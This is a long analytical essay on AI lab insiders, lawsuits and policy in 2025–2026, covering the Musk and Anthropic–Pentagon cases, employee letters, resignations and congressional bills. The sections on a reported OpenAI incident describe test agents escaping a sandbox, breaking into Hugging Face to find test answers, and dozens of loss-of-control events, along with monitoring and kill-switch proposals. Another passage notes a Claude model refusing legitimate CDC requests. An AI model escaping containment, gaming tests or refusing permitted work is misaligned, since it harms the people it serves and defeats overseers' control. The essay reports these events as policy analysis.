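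Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode denied that Musk funded it. A company may reasonably ask whether a rival who is suing it is secretly paying its critics, but messages to legislators about an AI safety bill would do little to answer that question. A former employee who learned of the demand might also hesitate before talking to a nonprofit again.

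Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He had revealed no secret, and OpenAI had already publicly defended what he was criticizing, so his fear suggests how little criticism some current employees thought they could safely make.

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

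### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over contract wording. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

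On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, if it refused. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

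### Staff at OpenAI and Google support a competitor

Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile written a joint letter urging their executives to put aside their differences and "stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). Nearly 900 people signed it (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The signatories needed the companies to act together because, if only one refused, the Pentagon could buy from another. Amazon and Microsoft took over Google's work on Project Maven after Google's staff forced the company out of the project in 2018.

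When Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI made its own agreement within hours, and seemed to Nolan to have accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said that its agreement protected the same limits by other means, which Amodei called "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned, but OpenAI kept the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

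Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had signed an amicus brief supporting the company. They signed in a personal capacity, and a team at the nonprofit Protect Democracy, which published *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, filed the brief for them.

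They argued mainly on technical grounds that today's models invent facts, that even the developers cannot fully explain the models' decisions, and that nobody can undo a mistaken killing. The Decoder quotes their comparison with a child's tricycle, which someone could ride on a motorway, though the law forbids it. They added that punishing a leading American lab would harm the country's competitiveness and discourage experts from debating AI's risks.

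Signing the brief took less courage than signing in support of SB 1047 had in 2024, when some signatories openly contradicted their employers. OpenAI itself had told the Pentagon that it opposed the designation. But signing the brief still carried some risk, because it meant criticising a government that had just tried to cut off one lab's business, and both of the signatories' employers wanted government contracts.

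### The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and members of Congress, but not Amodei or the engineers who signed the joint letter. Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Officials might not have time to do that during a missile attack.

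Thayer (2026) makes the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a conservative think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons to blacklist Anthropic, because Amodei had accepted that military decisions belong to the government and had repeatedly offered to help it change supplier. The democratic objection applies more strongly to the joint letter. Very few companies build the most capable models, and if all of them had refused together, their staff would in effect have set national military policy. The signatories could answer that Congress had not foreseen what AI can do with surveillance data, so "all lawful uses" might include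 things voters had never approved.

### Conflicting rulings

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on contract terms. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

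Lin cited the employees' brief twice, as evidence that the government's actions would discourage debate about AI. But the government had not disputed that part of Anthropic's case, so she would probably have reached the same result without the brief.

The appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the designation under the second law, sided with the government. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. The employees filed their brief there too, as did more than a dozen other groups supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters'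 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) says that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

Lin had accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. That evidence does not fully resolve the majority's concern, because a company could train a model to refuse certain tasks before handing it over. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nobody showed that this was deliberate, and Anthropic worked to fix it.

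On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the military's business. MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither court will decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

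### What a court offers an insider

Insiders who give evidence in court do so under oath. In a sworn declaration, Todor Markov accused Altman of misleading staff. He risked prosecution for perjury if he was lying, a risk he would not have taken by posting on social media. An amicus brief is not sworn evidence, so it is a poor place to introduce new facts, as the twelve former OpenAI employees discovered. The 2026 brief relied on expert opinion and the signatories' view of their own profession, which Lin could use.

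Judges also have to reach a decision. A senator can hear a witness and do nothing, but Lin had to rule on Anthropic's claims and give her reasons. She owed that ruling to the parties, though, and could have ignored the employees. Jennings and Bonta didn't have to answer the coalition's letter either, but they did have to decide whether to object to OpenAI's restructuring, because the company wanted to avoid a fight with the states.

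Speaking in court usually carries less legal risk than leaking. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read, as well as confidential reports to officials. A witness who answers a subpoena also has a much better defence against a claim for breach of contract than someone who calls a journalist. People who volunteer an amicus brief get less protection, but these two groups needed little. The former OpenAI employees were discussing a corporate structure that was already public, and OpenAI had released most former staff from their nondisparagement clauses in 2024. The 2026 signatories described weaknesses that were widely known among AI researchers.

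Insiders usually need someone else to bring the case. A researcher who believes a lab's next model is dangerous usually cannot sue to delay it, because they have suffered no injury that a court would recognise. Musk, by contrast, could claim that OpenAI had misused his donations, and Anthropic could point to lost contracts. A state can sometimes sue too, as California did against OpenAI in 2026.

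## Summer 2026: unheeded warnings at OpenAI and a letter from 1,134 employees

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. An AI agent is a program that uses a model and other tools to do tasks with little human direction. Months before the attack, two employees had reportedly warned executives that the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests, and the executives had replied that the tests had to move fast. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of AI labs asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. The two employees had objected to their managers' decisions, whereas many of the letter's signatories had managers who also signed it.

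### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", a computing environment that should have kept the agents off the internet, but the agents escaped through a software flaw and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on any other models, datasets or applications its customers use.

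OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face breach until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, some of them weeks before the breach. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents.

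Labs have a reason to run such tests without the safeguards in their public products, because they need to know what a thief or a determined user could make a model do. But a model without them needs closer monitoring, and the two employees had complained about OpenAI's monitoring.

### What two employees had told executives

Sheera Frenkel and two colleagues revealed the warnings on 29 September in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters had seen messages from employees who worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), the employees also said that OpenAI added no security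 measures afterwards. The messages are good evidence that the warnings existed, but the claim that OpenAI added no measures relies on two people who spoke without the company's permission.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and recognised that its safety work needed to improve faster. He described OpenAI's general approach but did not explain why the executives answered these two employees as they reportedly did.

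*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman a month later, on 29 October. The letter repeated the newspaper's account and asked him 11 sets of questions. Because it cites The New York Times, it does not independently confirm the warnings. It also says that Casar had already written to OpenAI about the attack, and that the company's reply on 31 August did not mention the warnings.

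Outsiders can't fairly judge how careless the executives were to go ahead without knowing how many similar warnings came to nothing. Managers at a large lab probably receive many worried emails, and the public knows about these two because an attack followed. The reported reply is still damaging, because it concerned the release date and not whether the employees were right.

Better monitoring might well have helped. In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident with its new monitoring system, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Detecting a breach in a replay is easier than detecting one live because the engineers already know what to look for, and a system that constantly raises false alarms would also catch a real attack. But the result suggests that OpenAI was able to build what the employees had asked for.

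California's SB 53 could have done little for them, because it does not require an executive who receives an ordinary email to act on it or show it to anyone else.

David Robinson, a former colleague who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, soon described a similar culture under his own name. He had helped write the company's framework for managing risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. In October he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wanted labs to copy the aviation and nuclear industries, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not become a disaster, according to 王's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). His experience makes the employees' account more plausible, but his judgement of the company's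 culture cannot confirm what particular executives wrote in an email.

### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, argues that the attack was foreseeable. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

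The complaint includes OpenAI's own count of how often it lost control of its agents during tests. The company told Bonta's office that this had happened more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. No employee had to leak the number, because a state can demand information that a lab's staff have promised to keep secret.

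Bonta is suing under the state's laws against unfair and deceptive business practices and against public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. The fines are less important. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, although a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled.

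In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The claim about other labs is fair, but their failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled its customers.

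### Whether the lawsuits rely on staff

The introduction to Bonta's complaint quotes OpenAI's staff once, from a passage in which current and former employees warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta uses the quotation to show that the danger is urgent. It is a forecast about AI in general, so it does not help prove what happened in July.

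The two employees' emails could be more useful to Bonta. He alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, and a warning sent to an executive is evidence of what that executive knew. He can demand such emails during the case even if the senders have signed nondisclosure agreements.

The states began acting without the emails. A group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama opened an investigation the same month. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI the day after The New York Times published its article at the end of September, probably too soon for the article to have been the reason. But the attorneys general already expected staff to be important witnesses. They told the company to preserve its records and to protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency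 From OpenAI*.

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed a separate suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* introduces their case with statements from chief executives, company documents and press reports instead of dissenting staff. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". This is a sensible choice for a plaintiff, because a company can dismiss an unhappy employee's opinion as a misunderstanding but will find it harder to disown its chief executive, who can also be quoted without anyone breaking a contract.

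### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

The 28 July letter was called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's few sentences in full. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

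They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop "technical and governance tools" that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a distinction that news reports sometimes missed. Gold, for example, wrote for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

If an American and a Chinese lab each agreed to stop their largest training runs for three months, each would want proof that the other had stopped, but neither would want to show a rival its code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that someone with enough information about a computation can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of the work a lab had declared and check that the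 results matched. These checks would not reveal a hidden data centre, so inspectors would also need to know where the advanced chips were.

### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison soon counted 1,324. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the first evening's signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

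| Company | Signatures | Share of staff on LinkedIn | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Wojciech Zaremba, co-founder; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
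| Meta | Not in Trask's count | – | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice president of AI research |

The percentages are rough. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees rather than the 10,473 on LinkedIn, the share of its staff who signed would be nearly 8%, still far below the 97% who demanded Altman's return in 2023.

Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that Ilya Sutskever also signed. Thezvi's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman or Demis Hassabis, and names xAI as the only lab conspicuously missing. None of the absentees is known to have publicly refused to sign, so their absence is weak evidence of what they thought.

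### How far the letter broke ranks

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who signed the letter barely broke ranks with their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive also signed it and both companies endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters the day after the letter appeared that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Joshua Achiam, who had feared for his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, signed the letter alongside the company's chief scientist.

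Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta may have risked more by signing, because Stan names only Anthropic and OpenAI as official supporters. The low share of signers at Google DeepMind is consistent with people signing more readily when their chief executive has signed. But Anthropic has also attracted many people who worry about safety, who might have signed even if Amodei had not.

The companies' support made the letter weaker evidence of dissent but more useful to politicians. A senator who cited the "right to warn" letter in 2024 was relying on thirteen people, most of whom had left their labs and six of whom were anonymous. A senator who cited this letter could point to the people in charge of the research. A reader who sometimes advises policymakers commented on thezvi's article that such letters give policymakers cover to act.

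### Competition with China

A slowdown that applied only to American labs could let Chinese labs overtake them. The signatories tried to answer this objection by asking for an international effort, and Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. But the Chinese government would have to agree, and both countries would need to trust the inspections.

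Amodei takes the competition seriously. Willison notes that in the same week, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's. This is compatible with signing the letter, because tools for checking on China would also make it safer for America to slow down. His support for pacing therefore probably depends on those tools working.

Another of thezvi's readers thought the letter would fail because American policy opposes giving international bodies control over a technology with military uses. The reader compared the signatories to the atomic physicists, who had built the bomb but had little say in politics. The physicists did fail to win international control, but the comparison overlooks their part in defeating the May-Johnson bill. The signatories of 2026, however, were asking a government to begin something new rather than to drop a particular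 bill, as the physicists had in 1945.

### Vagueness and self-interest

The letter did not specify an agency, a budget, a deadline or what should trigger a slowdown. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, pointed out that it neither described the interventions nor gave evidence likely to convince lawmakers. He proposed starting with more expertise inside government, greater transparency from the labs and stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

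Nate Soares of MIRI thought that the signatories had played down the danger. He wanted them to ask for an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi agreed about the danger but thought that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop". He was probably right, since companies might not have endorsed a request to stop, even one they had helped to draft. Winning their support meant that the letter left every difficult decision to someone else.

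The labs may also have wanted a rule that suited them. If one lab is four months ahead of its nearest rival and a government pauses development at both for six months, the leader keeps its lead and spends the pause selling the best model on the market. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made a similar complaint about licensing in 2023.

However, the labs would need the government's help even if their motives were pure, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, listed antitrust among the obstacles. The letter also did not yet propose a rule that could favour anyone, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed it although his lab was smaller and newer than the leading ones. Suspicions about the labs' motives will be easier to test once a proposal specifies who must slow down and who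 decides when.

### What the government and the companies did next

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to 王, companies that train and run the most advanced models promised to set up internal controls to keep the technology working as intended. American media called the promises voluntary and not legally binding. The letter had asked for tools that would work across companies and countries, but this part of the accord concerned each company's internal practices. By then a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had also drawn Congress's attention.

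OpenAI had already begun to slow down. In August it said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that in September the company was publicly asking for the whole race to slow. By the end of that month it had paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release one called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). The House Democrats wrote in October that the pause also covered testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. They asked OpenAI to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place, but could not require it to.

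On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued.

In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit run by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. So small an effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods during the delay, and the decision did not bind any other lab. The estimate depends on the forecasters' model and measures only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Six extra weeks of security work could matter more than those few days if it fixed a serious weakness.

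### Whether staff pressure caused the pauses

No public evidence so far shows that staff pressure caused either pause. At OpenAI, the evidence suggests that the attack did. Two employees had reportedly asked for better monitoring months earlier, without success. The company paused after its agents had broken into another firm, several states had started asking questions and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The letter appeared during the same weeks and may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI's leaders had endorsed the letter and needed no persuading to accept it in principle.

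By Trask's count, one in ten Anthropic employees had signed the letter. Amodei, their chief executive, had signed it too, so outsiders cannot tell who persuaded whom. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the signatories did not threaten to leave, so their employers faced no obvious penalty for doing nothing.

Staff may have had more influence on the idea itself. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while she was a safety researcher at the company, and that 394 of its employees eventually signed the letter. Wang co-wrote the paper, so the claim about the term is not independent. If it is true, an employee below executive rank supplied the word that Altman used on Capitol Hill and that Amodei put in the title of his November announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

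## September 2026: a resignation from Anthropic reaches Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the leading AI labs were gambling with people's lives. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Two other researchers had resigned publicly seven months earlier, and politicians had barely responded.

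### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma led a team at Anthropic that researched safeguards against misuse. On 9 February he announced in a public letter that he was resigning and hoped to study poetry. He warned that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific.

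Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, explained her resignation in The New York Times two days later. OpenAI had just begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company a growing incentive to exploit what people had confided to the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She suggested alternatives, including independent oversight with real power over how the company used personal data. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

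Neither resignation appears to have led to a bill or hearing. Sharma did not propose anything that a legislator could vote on. Hitzig did, but her subject was a legal business model that many other internet companies already used.

### What Jacob Coxon wrote

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. His job was to make models more capable, whereas Sharma and Jan Leike had worked on safety. He had done this work for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic.

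His post said that AI researchers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026) sets out his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. It was inadequate, in his view, because researchers who saw the dangers carried on, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

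In an interview with Axios the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He worried that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". He added that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive inside the lab and helped people justify pressing on. His charge of irresponsibility is weaker than it first sounded, because he was objecting to the race itself and had no hidden failure to report.

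Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. If his pay was near the median that Ganz and Koch reported for the company's engineers, six months' equity was worth about $120,000 to $160,000, and he also gave up everything he would have earned later. Daniel Kokotajlo put far more at risk in 2024, but that was equity he had already earned.

### What his colleagues confirmed

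Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about what researchers believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

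Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who were still at Anthropic, supported Coxon's account. Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years", according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

These replies are good evidence of what some senior researchers think, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because Hubinger gave a personal estimate and no calculation. He did not endorse Coxon's claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. His most useful admission for policymakers was that the company lacked a plan, because he led the relevant research and would know whether it had one. He could say this without losing his job, at a company whose chief executive had often warned of similar dangers.

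Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The company had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

### The complaint that he offered no evidence or proposal

Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that frightened legislators would write terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

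Krietzberg was right about that, although several headlines called Coxon a whistleblower. But asking for internal emails makes sense only if he had damning ones, and he told Axios he had seen no such failure at Anthropic. Publishing confidential messages would also have exposed him to a lawsuit.

Coxon's lack of a proposal was a more serious weakness. He mainly urged other researchers to call for different conditions before training a superintelligent system they did not understand. A senator who found this convincing still had to decide what those conditions should be. Forlini did credit him for giving up his shares and for making it easier for colleagues to speak.

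Some politicians did not believe him. The senior Democrat on a congressional committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong", and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject.

### The first week in Congress

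The members who called for action in the first few days were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

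Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The leaders who control the agenda were less interested. The House had only four days left in session before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could "self-police", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

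Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Critics had argued since 2023 that the labs' leaders wanted rules that would hurt smaller rivals more. That explanation does not fit Coxon, who had left the industry and owned no Anthropic shares.

Coxon's post also came in a week of other alarming news. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published his own warning, and Cawley (2026) reported in *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* that Pachocki too wanted development to slow down. Members of Congress had been reading about escaped AI agents since July.

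### Which bills came first

Most of the bills that lawmakers promoted in September already existed in some form.

| Proposal | Before 8 September | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in September 2025 | Energy Department programme to test advanced models |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Draft published in June 2026 | Public safety frameworks; state laws on AI development overridden for three years |
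| Lieu and Moran | Lieu campaigning for a kill switch by early August 2026 | Kill switch; Homeland Security could order a model shut down |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Built on a bill from the previous Congress | Under negotiation |
| Sanders and Casar | Not yet introduced | Permanent ban on superintelligence |

On 6 August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the reason for a kill switch, a means for people to turn a model off. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave a similar reason in mid-September in a letter asking for a vote on their testing bill. They wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) credits the insiders' warnings with reviving these existing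 proposals. The letter suggests that the attacks influenced at least these two senators as much as the warnings did.

The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar has the clearest link to Coxon, because Sanders announced it in response to his post. They presented it on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet. People who broke the ban on superintelligence could face 20 years in prison, which *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News) compares to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and he and Casar had the bill ready in two weeks, so they may have been working on it before Coxon resigned.

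### The Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The bill most likely to pass in 2026 was one that senators were negotiating in private. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working on it with two Republicans, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. Thune could help it get time on the Senate floor. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce it the following week.

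The three senators had not yet agreed on a text, although some outlets wrote that they had already co-sponsored a bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cited people familiar with the talks who said Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the senators' work. But Senate aides told Roll Call that the effort built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, and Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had described lobbying over a federal agreement in June. The resignation therefore did not start the work, though it may well have sped it up.

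Their main idea was a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a company was taking those steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, added that the draft would let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

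Such a duty could have allowed the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring to take their concern to the government. If the commerce secretary had asked OpenAI before the July attack to prove that it was monitoring its agents properly during tests, the company would have had to describe its monitoring in writing. An employee who knew the description was wrong could then have reported a specific false statement to the government. Without the duty, the employees could only ask their executives to reconsider.

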